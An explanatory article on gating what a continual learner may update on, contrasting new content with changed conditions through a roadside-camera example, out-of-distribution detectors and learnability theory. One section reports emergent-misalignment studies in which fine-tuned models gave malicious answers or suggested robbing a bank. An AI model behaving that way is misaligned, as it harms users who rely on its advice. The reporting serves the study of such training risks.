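# New content or changed conditions: deciding what a continual learner may learn from

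## Why does a continual learner need a gate on its updates?

Most machine-learning models stop changing when their makers release them. A continual learner keeps changing its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its memory in response to the inputs it receives after deployment. This is useful because the world rarely stays as it was when the training data was collected. It also creates a problem that Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, described as the stability-plasticity dilemma. A recognition system needs plasticity, the capacity to change usefully in response to new data, but it must also remain stable when irrelevant events occur. A neural network that does not remain stable may suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which the parameter changes for new material corrupt what the network learned before.

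One way to manage this is an update gate, a rule that decides for each input whether the learner may change in response. The learner can still answer a rejected input without learning from it. The gate discussed here should block inputs whose content is new and admit familiar content under new conditions, such as different lighting or a noisy sensor.

### A camera that keeps learning

Suppose a roadside camera sorts passing vehicles into cars, vans, lorries and motorcycles. Its makers trained its model on labelled photographs from clear days. Nobody labels the images it takes after installation, so it relies on test-time adaptation (TTA), which means updating a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. A common method is entropy minimisation, in which each update makes the model more confident in its own predictions. If the model gives a shape in the fog a 60% chance of being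 a van and a 40% chance of being a car, the entropy of that prediction, −Σ p ln p, is 0.67. An update that changes the probabilities to 90% and 10% lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the shape really was a van, the model is now better at recognising vans in fog.

When fog reaches the roadside camera, or a maintenance crew fits a new lens that shifts all the colours, every passing vehicle still belongs to one of the four categories, and the model should adapt. A deer on the road belongs to none of them, but the model's four probabilities must still add up to one, so the deer may come out as 60% van. The same update that adapts the model to fog or a new lens then makes it more confident that a deer is a van. Because all predictions use the same parameters, the update can also shift the boundary between vans and cars. Researchers call TTA "open-set" when some inputs, like the deer, belong to unknown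 classes.

### Why confine a learner to its domain?

The case for confining updates is that training on one kind of input can change behaviour on another. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) on code with deliberate security holes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and also produced it with bad advice. A model trained only on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four model families it covers.

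The training data doesn't have to look harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible economics answers with a right-wing or left-wing slant. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning shifted in the same direction, while its answers to neutral questions about jigsaw puzzles barely changed. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a similar spread with images. They fine-tuned a small model on pictures of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated everyday photographs. Its misalignment score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100, counting the worst of three responses. They also report a score of 39.12 when only a tenth of the data was harmful, but the paper gives the same score and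 margin of error for a different experiment, so the figure needs checking.

This evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where someone supplies the target answers, and not from systems like a camera adapting on an unlabelled stream. Novelty did not cause the misalignment either. GPT-4o already knew a lot about code, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues saw no such effect when they framed the insecure code as educational. A gate that tests only for new content could well have let the harmful version through. Once someone notices the damage, undoing it can take little data. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless training examples. The narrower lesson for other learners is that anyone who lets a system update on unvetted material cannot assume the effects will be limited to that material. *Continual Safety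 Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) goes further and treats the weakening of safety behaviour as a structural property of fine-tuning itself, even on benign data.

Confinement is a precaution, then, and its value depends on the gate telling the deer from the fog.

### Two kinds of shift and four kinds of input

Here x is an input, y is its true category, and Y is the set of categories in the training data. The camera's training photographs follow some distribution P_train, and the images it receives in use follow P_use.

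Under covariate shift the inputs look or sound different, but the categories and their relation to the inputs stay the same:

P_use(x) ≠ P_train(x), while P_use(y | x) = P_train(y | x) and y remains in Y.

Fog changes which images arrive. It does not change the correct label for any of them. Under semantic shift, also called semantic novelty, some inputs belong to categories or subject matter absent from the original training data:

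P_use(y ∉ Y) > 0.

The deer is such an input. In *Open-world continual learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2024) build the same idea into the classifier, as a function f: X → Y ∪ {O}, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of known classes, and O is the label for everything else. Their definition depends only on the class label, so a van in thick fog counts as familiar however odd it looks. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line in harder cases, but these definitions are enough for the camera example.

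Content and conditions can vary independently, which gives four kinds of input.

| Content | Conditions | At the roadside | The gate should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Old | A van on a clear day | Admit |
| Familiar | Changed (csID) | A van in fog, or through the new lens | Admit |
| New | Old | A deer on a clear day | Block |
| New | Changed (csOOD) | A deer in fog | Block |

The abbreviations stand for covariate-shifted in-distribution and covariate-shifted out-of-distribution. The gate should admit a photograph of a van in fog and block one of a deer on a clear day, even though the deer photograph may be much closer to the training photographs in brightness, contrast and background.

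A gate can make two kinds of error. A false block occurs when it rejects familiar content because the appearance has changed. If the gate blocks a hundred images of vans in fog, the camera learns from none of them and recognizes vans in fog as poorly in March as it did in November. A false admission occurs when the gate lets the learner update on new content, and the camera starts labeling deer as vans with high confidence. Judging a gate requires both error rates, because either error is easy to avoid alone. A gate that rejects everything makes no false admissions, but the camera never updates. Admitting everything eliminates false blocks but is equivalent to plain TTA.

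### From a score to a decision

Most gates contain an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a function that scores how far an input lies from the training distribution. An input counts as OOD if its score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually measure a detector's quality by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random OOD input higher than a random in-distribution input. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

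The AUROC here is the share of vehicle–deer pairs in which the deer scores higher, where a higher score means "further from training". For example, a van in fog scores 0.2, a lorry in fog 0.4 and a motorcycle through the new lens 0.7, while a deer on a clear day scores 0.6 and a deer in fog 0.9. Three vehicles and two deer make six pairs. The deer at 0.9 outranks all three vehicles, and the deer at 0.6 outranks the van and the lorry but not the motorcycle. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%. (A tie would count as half.) In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning*, He and Zhu instead sweep the threshold and take the area under the curve of true against false positives, which gives the same number.

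To deploy the gate, an operator has to choose a threshold, and no threshold gets all five images right. At 0.5 the gate blocks both deer but also the motorcycle, which is a false block. At 0.8 it admits all three vehicles but also one of the deer, which is a false admission. At 0.65 it makes both mistakes. A gate with a respectable AUROC can still make many such mistakes. He and Zhu's best average AUROC on small photographs was 75%, but at a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images, 79% of the new ones also got through. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how often each kind of input appears. If the three vehicles in the example appeared a hundred times as often while the number of deer stayed at two, the AUROC would remain 83%, but a threshold of 0.5 would produce a hundred false blocks for every two deer it stopped.

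### An early gate: the vigilance test

Explicit gates on learning go back to the 1980s. Adaptive resonance theory (ART) began as an account of how a brain learns to recognise patterns in a changing environment, and led to a family of neural networks. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, trace the first engineering version, ART 1, to a 1987 paper by Carpenter and Grossberg.

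ART 1 works on strings of zeros and ones, where a one means that a feature is present. Each category has a stored template w. When an input I arrives, the network picks the category that responds most strongly and computes the match

|I AND w| / |I|,

that is, the share of the input's features that the template also contains. If the match is at least the vigilance threshold, the network may update that category, and the new template is I AND w. If the match falls short, the network sets the category aside and tries the next best. When no existing category passes, it creates a new one, whose template starts as a copy of the input.

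The roadside camera checks for four features: a long body, a shadow on the road, a blurred outline and moving legs. Its stored template for a van is w = 1100, a long body with a shadow. A van in fog also has a blurred outline, so its input is I = 1110. The template shares two of the input's three ones, which gives a match of 2/3, or about 0.67. The input therefore passes a threshold of 0.6 but not one of 0.8.

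Now a deer appears on a clear day, encoded as 1101 (long body, shadow, sharp outline, legs). It also shares two features out of three, so its match is also 0.67, and any threshold treats it and the foggy van alike. The update gate has to distinguish a poor match caused by the weather from one caused by the animal, but the ratio measures only how poor the match is.

The formula also penalizes extra features but not missing ones, because it divides by the number of features in the input. Suppose fog hides the shadow and the van arrives as 1000. The match is 1/1, so the input passes at any threshold, and the update shrinks the template to 1000. That template can never regain the shadow, because AND can only delete ones. If the van instead arrives as 1110, it passes at a threshold of 0.6 but leaves the template at 1100, so the learner admits the input without learning anything about fog.

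Carpenter and Grossberg knew that a mismatch has no fixed meaning. They compare two patterns of three features that disagree on one with two patterns of thirty-one features that disagree on the same one. The network may treat the mismatch as a signal in the short patterns and put them in separate categories, but treat it as noise in the long ones. One extra feature gives a match of 0.67 in an input of three features and 0.97 in an input of thirty-one. Measuring a mismatch in proportion to the input is sensible, but it is a poor guide to what caused the mismatch. In a richly detailed image, the deer's legs could be the one feature in thirty-one. Carpenter and Grossberg correct such mistakes with feedback from outside the network. When negative reinforcement follows a wrong recognition, vigilance rises and the network separates inputs more finely. A camera on an unlabelled stream gets no such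 feedback, so the designer has to choose the threshold, which Brito da Silva and colleagues describe as difficult.

### The same detector for the opposite purpose

Rejection in ART 1 protects the old category, but it does not stop the system from learning the rejected input. With a threshold of 0.8, the deer fails the test for "van" and gets its own category. In much current research, this outcome is the goal. In open-world continual learning, a system should notice what it has never seen and then learn it.

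Kim and colleagues work this out for class-incremental learning, where a classifier learns one batch of classes after another and mostly loses access to the earlier training data. Say the camera learns vehicles first and animals later. The probability it assigns to "deer" is the probability that the image belongs to the animal batch, multiplied by the probability that it shows a deer if it does. Suppose that, for a photo of a deer, the animal part gives "deer" a probability of 0.9 and the vehicle part gives "van" 0.95. If the system cannot tell which batch the image belongs to, it gives each a probability of 0.5. Then "deer" gets 0.45 and "van" gets 0.475, so the camera reports a van even though its animal part identified the deer correctly. Kim and colleagues prove that good prediction within each batch, together with good detection of inputs from outside the batch, is necessary and sufficient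 for good class-incremental learning.

The proof makes detection central to learning new classes, but it leaves the roadside problem largely unsolved. Their notion of novelty does not cover changed conditions, and they assume that labelled training data is already available for each new batch. They make this assumption because a system generally cannot obtain labels for new classes or check the detector's decisions without people, and any detection error carries over into later learning. He and Zhu use a detector for a similar purpose, but without labels. In their example, a phone app that recognises food should first separate new dishes from the ones it knows, so that it does not treat every incoming photograph as a new class.

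A "new" flag can therefore either block an update or prompt the system to learn, and the effect of a wrong flag depends on which it does. If the detector mistakenly flags a lorry in fog, the confined camera loses the chance to learn from that image. In an open-world system, a person can label the image "lorry", which gives the system a labelled example of a lorry in fog. That is better than anything the unattended camera could have got from the image. Without the person, the open-world system may create a spurious class for foggy lorries. For the five images above, an operator with staff to check flagged images would probably choose the threshold of 0.5 and accept one needless check of a motorcycle. In an unattended gate, the same threshold would make the camera lose its only example through the new lens.

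## Where does new content end and a change of conditions begin?

A deer is plainly new content for a camera that sorts vehicles. Other inputs are harder to place, because whether their content counts as new depends on what the classifier is for. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a cat shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles.

### The cat depends on the task

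A cat is new by label to a classifier trained only to separate dogs from vehicles, since "cat" is not a training category. But the classifier may have learned a boundary between animals and vehicles, which fits the training photographs as well as one between dogs and vehicles. If so, the cat is familiar content in a new form, because it is an animal of a kind the training data happened to leave out. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift" and compare it to cases where biased data collection lets one subgroup dominate a wider category, as dogs do here for animals.

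Whether the gate should admit the cat depends on what the classifier is used for. Someone counting dogs in a park wants the cat blocked, because an update would teach the model that cats are dogs. Someone who wants a warning when any animal walks onto a road wants the cat admitted. The photograph and the trained network may be identical in both cases, and the training labels fit both boundaries, so someone has to state the task.

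To build a test set of clearly new categories, Yang and colleagues had to make this choice for a thousand categories at once. They used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific, and widened each training category as far as they could without including another training category. Suppose "thing" splits into "animal" and "vehicle", and "animal" splits into "dog", "cat" and "horse". If the training categories are dogs and vehicles, "dog" can widen to "animal", so a cat does not count as new. If horses are added to the training data, "dog" can no longer widen to "animal", because that would include horses, and the cat becomes new although nothing about cats has changed. Similarly, a tractor is new to the roadside camera, which splits vehicles into four types, but it would be familiar to a camera that only separates vehicles from pedestrians.

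A tree of concepts doesn't settle every case. WordNet doesn't link "herbivore" to "cattle", and because of such gaps Yang and colleagues dropped every category under "organism". Violas and violins are different categories, but people can hardly tell them apart in photographs unless they are side by side. Nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, and "scuba diver" is a training category. The team spent 20 hours choosing 637 categories that avoid such problems and another six hours removing mislabelled images. Results on the remaining 31,807 images show how well detectors work where the line is fairly clear, but a deployed gate will also receive the kinds of cases that the team removed.

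### When the fog removes the content

The definitions so far assume that an image still shows what was in front of the camera. Fog mixes light from the scene with a uniform grey. If a share t of the scene's light gets through, and the fog has a brightness of 220, the camera records

t × scene + (1 − t) × 220.

Suppose a patch of a van has a brightness of 200 and the same patch of a deer has a brightness of 100. When 30% of the light gets through, the camera records 214 for the van and 184 for the deer, so the difference shrinks from 100 to 30. When 0.1% gets through, the values are 219.98 and 219.88, and a camera that stores whole numbers records 220 for both. If this happens across the whole frame, the van and the deer produce the same grey image, and a gate that receives only the image can't treat them differently.

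Blocking the grey frame is sensible, even though the van belongs to a familiar class and a gate based on class labels should admit it. Nothing left in the frame distinguishes a van from a lorry, so entropy minimisation would only make the model more certain of a guess. The point at which that information is lost depends partly on the camera. One that stored two decimal places could still separate 219.98 from 219.88.

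### Four definitions and one van

Researchers have proposed several ways to separate new content from changed conditions, and these methods give different answers for the same image. Suppose a van passes the roadside camera after the crew has fitted the new lens. Because the lens shifts the colours, the model gives the image a 60% chance of being a lorry and a 40% chance of being a van.

A gate that decides by class label admits the image, because vans are in the training data. Without a label, however, entropy minimisation may raise the model's probability for "lorry" from 60% to 90%, a harmful update even though the gate decided correctly.

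*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as two axes. The van has a small semantic shift and a moderate covariate shift, so a gate that blocks only on the semantic axis admits it. The two axes match the four kinds of input in the previous section. They also let an operator set a limit on each axis, so that a gate can reject familiar content when the fog is too thick to learn from. A gate that uses a single novelty score can reject that content only if it also blocks every input that is equally unusual for any other reason.

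Wang and colleagues' formal definition is narrower than the two axes suggest. Their covariate shift matches the earlier definition, but in their semantic shift the probability of each category given an image changes while the distribution of images stays the same. Taken literally, this excludes the deer, because adding deer photographs changes the distribution of images. It fits a case where the same images get different labels, such as a road authority deciding that camper vans now count as cars. The axes are more useful to a gate than the formula, though measuring how far along the semantic axis a cat lies still requires a taxonomy. Wang and colleagues argue that, for this reason, small image collections with no explicit taxonomy are poorly suited to defining semantic shift.

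Averly and Chao (2023) instead aim to find inputs that one particular deployed model fails to predict correctly, whatever kind of shift caused the failure, as Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) describe the approach in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* Such a gate blocks the van because the model misclassifies it as a lorry, but would admit another van seen through the same lens if the model classified it correctly. There is a good argument for this when nobody supplies labels, because a confident update on a wrong answer reinforces the error. But the gate then blocks the familiar images that the model most needs to learn and admits those it already handles. Viviers and colleagues object that every model has its own criteria for rejecting the same data. For a continual learner, those criteria also change with each update. And since an unattended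 camera cannot check whether a prediction is correct, its gate would have to estimate failure from something else, such as low confidence.

Viviers and colleagues prefer a definition that does not depend on a classifier. They blur each image with a filter and treat the blurred version, x_L (the low frequencies), as its content. They treat the fine detail that the filter removes, x_H (the high frequencies), as a sign of the conditions. In semantic shift, the distribution of x_L changes while the distribution of x_H given x_L stays roughly the same, and in covariate shift the reverse happens.

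Blurring a row of pixels with brightness 90, 110, 90, 110 gives about 100 everywhere and leaves a remainder of −10, +10, −10, +10. Grain from a failing sensor mainly alters the remainder, so it correctly counts as a change of conditions under this definition. If the new lens adds 30 to every pixel, the blurred row rises to 130 and the remainder stays the same. The lens then counts as new content, and the gate blocks the van. Fog that lets through 30% of the light moves the blurred row to 184 and shrinks the remainder to ±3. Both parts change, so the image fits neither definition. Viviers and colleagues designed their method to detect sensor faults, not to control learning, and they acknowledge that covariate shifts can affect all frequency bands, including through changes in contrast. This is a serious weakness for a gate, because fog and new lenses are the changes it most ought to let through.

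| What the definition goes by | The misread van through the new lens | What the gate admits |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | Admit | Any image of a known category, however it looks |
| Two axes | Admit, unless the operator also limits conditions | Familiar content, up to a chosen severity of conditions |
| Failure of this model | Block | Images that the model already classifies correctly |
| Image frequency | Block | Images whose blurred version resembles the training data |

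The class label is the best starting point for an update gate, provided the operator writes down the taxonomy and the level at which it applies. It is the only one of the four definitions that refers directly to what the operator wants to protect. The failure-based definition works better as a second check on whether an admitted image is safe to learn from without a label.

### What an unlabelled stream can reveal

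Even with a taxonomy, the gate needs a way to decide which images belong in each category. Comparing the camera's labelled training photographs with the stream of unlabelled ones from the road is not enough.

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, work out conditions under which it is. In their setting a new class appears in the unlabelled data while the known classes also change, which they call background shift. If α is the share of new content, the images in use follow

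P_use = (1 − α) P_known + α P_new,

where P_known may differ from the training distribution. They make two assumptions. Some detector in the family of models under consideration must be able to separate the new class from the known ones without error. And every known-class image that can occur in use must also have been possible in training. Known images may become much more or less common, but no wholly unfamiliar kind of known image may appear.

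Under these assumptions, anything that occurs in use but could not have occurred in training must be new. Now suppose the makers of the roadside camera had included a little fog in the training photographs.

| Kind of image | Share of training | Share in use | Use ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on a clear day | 98% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Vehicle in fog | 2% | 55% | 27.5 |
| Deer | 0% | 5% | No upper limit |

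A common approach is to train a "domain discriminator", a classifier that distinguishes training images from images seen in use. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, it would learn the ratios in the last column and rank the deer highest. With a random sample of only 100 training photographs, however, there is a 13% chance that none contain fog, in which case foggy vehicles look as new as deer.

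Chaudhari and colleagues instead propose CoLOR, a method that considers detectors that flag at least a chosen share of the images in use and picks the one that flags the fewest training images. The practical version tries several shares and keeps the detector that flags the most images in use while flagging less than 1% of the training images. In the example, a detector that flags only deer catches 5% of the images in use and no training images. One that also flags fog catches 60%, but it flags 2% of the training images, which is over the limit, so the method chooses the deer-only detector. If fog had made up only 0.5% of the training photographs, the detector that flags both would have passed, and the gate would have blocked every vehicle in fog. Familiar conditions therefore need to be common enough in training that flagging them would exceed the limit.

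Given the assumptions, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a learner can provably identify the new class. For limited data, Chaudhari and colleagues study a simplified problem with one known class, linear models, Gaussian noise and more dimensions than examples. They prove that when the new class is rare and the background shift is large relative to the signal that marks the new class, a domain discriminator has an AUROC below 50% and the constrained rule has one above 90%, with high probability. If the training set and the unlabelled set are the same size, "rare" means that fewer than one unlabelled image in 512 is new. The theorem explains why one learning rule can beat another, but it does not guarantee an AUROC of 90% on real images.

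Their experiments are more encouraging, within limits. One used photographs of scenes, with indoor scenes as known classes, outdoor scenes as new ones and about 7% new content. The background shift came from changing the proportions of subtypes within each known class. CoLOR reached an average AUROC of 98% under this shift, against 91% for the discriminator, and both reached 100% without it. In another experiment, on Amazon product reviews, the known categories shifted between positive and negative sentiment, and the new class was an unknown product category. CoLOR reached 79% and the discriminator 72%. None of these experiments tested a new lens or a first encounter with fog.

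The original roadside camera breaks the second assumption. Its makers trained it only on clear days, so vehicles in fog and deer both have a training share of zero. Suppose the stream contains two unfamiliar groups of images, one of blurred boxes and one of thin shapes with odd colours. The boxes could be vans in fog and the thin shapes deer. Or the boxes could be a row of skips left by the road and the thin shapes motorcycles seen through the new lens. The unlabelled images and their proportions could be exactly the same in both cases, so any procedure that blocks the right group in one case will block the wrong group in the other.

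Chaudhari and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. Garg and colleagues (2022) had shown that a learner can find the new class if only the proportions of the known classes change and there is a region of inputs in which the new class never appears and the known classes are fully distinct. Such a region is no longer enough once the appearance of the known classes can change too. For any algorithm, there are distributions with such a region on which its expected error is at least 50%, even though some classifier could label them without error.

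### What a detector cannot learn from familiar examples

CoLOR examines the stream before it decides, but many detectors train only on known classes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove impossibility results for these detectors in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best performance its family of models can achieve as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and new distributions under consideration.

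If "every combination" means all that could exist, detection is not learnable by any family of models that contains at least two different ways of splitting inputs into known and new. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either known or new content. Suppose all vehicles form one known class and training now includes the thickest fog, so that 20% of vehicle images and 20% of deer images are the same grey frame. Let α again be the share of new content. If the gate admits the grey frame, its error is 0.2α. If it blocks the frame, its error is 0.2(1 − α). When a tenth of the images are deer, the error is 0.02 for admitting and 0.18 for blocking. When nine tenths are deer, these values swap. The best decision depends on α, and a training set containing only vehicles has no information about α.

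Fang and colleagues turn this into a test. Detection can be learnable only if the lowest achievable error on the mixture equals the weighted sum of the lowest errors on known inputs and on new inputs. In the example, both of those separate errors are zero, because a gate that admits everything makes no mistakes on vehicles and one that blocks everything makes none on deer. The lowest error on the mixture is 0.02 when α is 0.1, so the test fails. With a single known class, any overlap makes detection unlearnable for both standard fully connected networks and thresholds on common confidence scores. Fang and colleagues conjecture that some overlapping cases remain learnable when there are several known classes.

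Removing the overlap doesn't fully solve the problem. Detection is still not learnable across all non-overlapping combinations if the family of models meets three conditions: it has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way), for every input at least one of its models classifies that input as new, and there is no limit on how many inputs its models can classify as known. This is surprising because a finite VC dimension is normally enough for ordinary supervised learning.

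Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the results to AUROC. They show that ranking inputs, like choosing a threshold, is not possible in general, even though AUROC does not depend on α. They prove corresponding impossibility results for ranking both with and without overlap.

These theorems rule out a universal detector, but not a good detector for a particular job. Fang and colleagues (2022) also show that detection is learnable with suitable models when a clear gap separates known from new inputs. They associate this case with new images that differ from the training data in both category and style. Here that is csOOD, new content under changed conditions, which is easy for a detector that reacts to either. Detection may not be learnable when new images resemble the known ones, and Fang and colleagues leave the general question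 open. Their framework also assumes that images of known categories seen in use follow the training distribution. It doesn't cover a van in fog if training contained no fog, so the positive result gives no assurance that a gate will admit the van.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one guarantee for all cases, from non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. This is a fair correction for someone who runs one camera on one road and doesn't need a guarantee for every possible road. But it doesn't help to choose between the two explanations of the unlabelled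 stream, because more data of the same kind fits both equally well.

### Separating content from conditions without labels

A model could also learn to represent content and conditions as separate factors, so that the gate can use only the content. Researchers call this disentanglement, meaning that a change in one underlying factor should change only one part of the model's internal representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee disentanglement.

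Suppose two independent factors produce every image, where z₁ measures how unusual the content is and z₂ how unusual the conditions are. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define two other factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent and standard normal. A model based on u₁ and u₂ can generate exactly the same collection of images, so the images give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. But a gate that treats u₁ as content will make mistakes. A van in thick fog has z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2, and an unusual animal on a clear day has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0. Both have u₁ = 1.41, so the gate cannot distinguish them by u₁, although the two images may look nothing alike.

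The theorem generalises this beyond normal distributions. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. No unsupervised method can therefore be sure to recover the true factors for arbitrary data of this kind. A method may still succeed when the model and the data share some helpful structure, which Locatello and colleagues call an inductive bias, and a classifier with labels may still learn to recognise vans.

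They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images such as coloured shapes and rendered cars. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors, so an operator could have a model that separates fog from content without being able to tell that it does.

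A little outside information can help separate content from conditions. In the two-factor example, suppose someone confirms that one foggy image shows an ordinary van. Its content is then z₁ = 0, so its position at u₁ = 1.41 and u₂ = −1.41 must be due to the fog alone. That fixes the direction in which conditions vary, and the direction at right angles to it is content. Real images have many more factors and don't combine them so simply, so one label won't be enough. Locatello and colleagues also point to known relations between samples, especially in video. At the roadside, fog affects every vehicle for an hour or more, while a deer appears in only a few frames. A gate that compares neighbouring frames can use that difference, but only because its designer has assumed that conditions last longer than new content does.

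## How well do standard novelty detectors tell the two apart?

Most published OOD detectors score one image at a time, using numbers that an ordinary classifier already computes. They need no labels for images collected on the road and often no retraining, so a gate can run them with little extra work. Researchers have tested them mostly on photographs and with the classifier's parameters frozen. Those tests measure how well a gate would sort its inputs, but not what a learner would learn from the inputs that get through.

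### Four scores and a change of light

An image classifier works in two steps. It turns the image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, a, in which each number responds to some pattern in the image. It then compares a with a stored weight vector w_k for each class k, which gives the class a raw score called a logit, z_k. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, write the largest logit in a form that applies to every class:

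z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖a‖ cos θ_k,

where ‖a‖ is the length of the feature vector and θ_k is the angle between it and the class's weights. A positive logit can therefore fall because the image points away from the class, or because the whole feature vector has become shorter.

Four common detectors build a novelty score from these quantities. As before, a higher score means "further from training".

| Detector | Novelty score |
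|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max_k p_k, where p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) |
| Energy | −ln Σ_k exp(z_k) |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min_k (a − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ_k) |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖ a/‖a‖ − b_m ‖ |

Here p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to class k, and μ_k is the average feature vector of that class in training. The covariance matrix C describes how the training features vary around those averages. The vector b_m is the m-th closest training feature vector, after scaling every vector to length one.

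Suppose a classifier gives a van on a clear day logits of 6 for "van", 3 for "car", 2 for "lorry" and 0 for "motorcycle". The softmax probability of "van" is 93% and the energy is −6.1. If dusk halves the length of the feature vector without changing its direction, every logit halves, the probability drops to 71% and the energy rises to −3.3. A deer in daylight with logits of 4, 2.5, 1 and 1 for the same classes has a 76% probability of "van" and an energy of −4.3. Both detectors score the van at dusk as more novel than the deer.

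Something like this can happen in real networks. Zhao and colleagues tested the size of the feature vector as a detector on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of small, artificially corrupted photographs. At the start of their run, for reasons they don't know, familiar images had smaller feature vectors than new ones, and the AUROC under the first corruption, random noise, was 48%.

Energy also changes when all the logits shift by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If poor light lowers all four logits by 2, the energy rises by 2.

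The Mahalanobis distance scales each deviation by the variation seen in training. Suppose one feature measures body shape, with a variance of 4 among the training vans, and another measures contrast, with a variance of 0.01 because every training photograph was taken on a clear day. A van at dusk with an average shape but a contrast that is off by 0.5 scores 0.5²/0.01 = 25. A deer with normal contrast but a shape that is off by 6 scores 6²/4 = 9, so the detector rates the van as more novel than the deer. A given change in conditions raises the score more when the training conditions varied less.

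Nearest-neighbour distance is unaffected by a shorter feature vector, because it scales every vector to length one. But a change of light can also change the vector's direction, for example by weakening the features for edges more than those for colour. If dusk turns the van's vector 40 degrees away from the training vans and the deer's is only 30 degrees away, the van's distance is 0.68 and the deer's is 0.52, so the van scores as more novel. Adding a few photographs taken at dusk to the training data may not help. With m = 50 the detector measures the distance to the 50th closest training image, and if only ten training images show vans at dusk, the 50th will still be a clear-day one.

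These made-up numbers show only that the formulas allow a van at dusk to score higher than a deer. Finding out how often this happens requires measurement.

### Familiar objects as paintings, sketches and blurred photographs

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the 637 new categories described in the previous section. They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier. All 13 were trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The nine detectors include the four above and ViM, which takes the energy and adds a measure of how far the features stray from the directions in which training features mostly vary.

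Yang and colleagues first used ordinary ImageNet photographs as the familiar images, then replaced them with three sets that show ImageNet categories in a changed form. ImageNet-C contains photographs with software corruptions such as blur and altered brightness. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, including paintings, origami and tattoos, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches. The new-class photographs stayed the same throughout. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar images from new-class ones, averaged over the 13 networks.

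| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |

Softmax and ViM are equally good on ordinary photographs. On renditions, softmax does slightly worse than chance, while ViM gives the familiar object the higher novelty score in about 64% of pairs. All nine detectors have AUROCs below 50% on both renditions and sketches. Inverting a score doesn't solve the problem, because performance on ordinary photographs then drops. An inverted nearest-neighbour score would separate sketches from new classes with an AUROC of 73.7%, but its AUROC on ordinary photographs would fall to 40.7%.

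A tattoo of a dog differs from a photograph of a dog much more than a van in fog differs from a van in clear weather. The results on corrupted photographs are therefore a better guide to how the detectors would perform on the roadside camera. On those photographs, softmax was the best of the nine detectors and reached only 55.5%.

Yang and colleagues also report results for a gate set to block 75% of new-class images. With softmax, the gate wrongly blocks 18% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier labels correctly, a rate that many operators might accept. But it also wrongly blocks 53.6% of the corrupted photographs that the classifier still labels correctly. That figure rises to 67.4% with energy, 85.3% with ViM and 92.3% with nearest neighbour.

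### Do the scores react to appearance itself?

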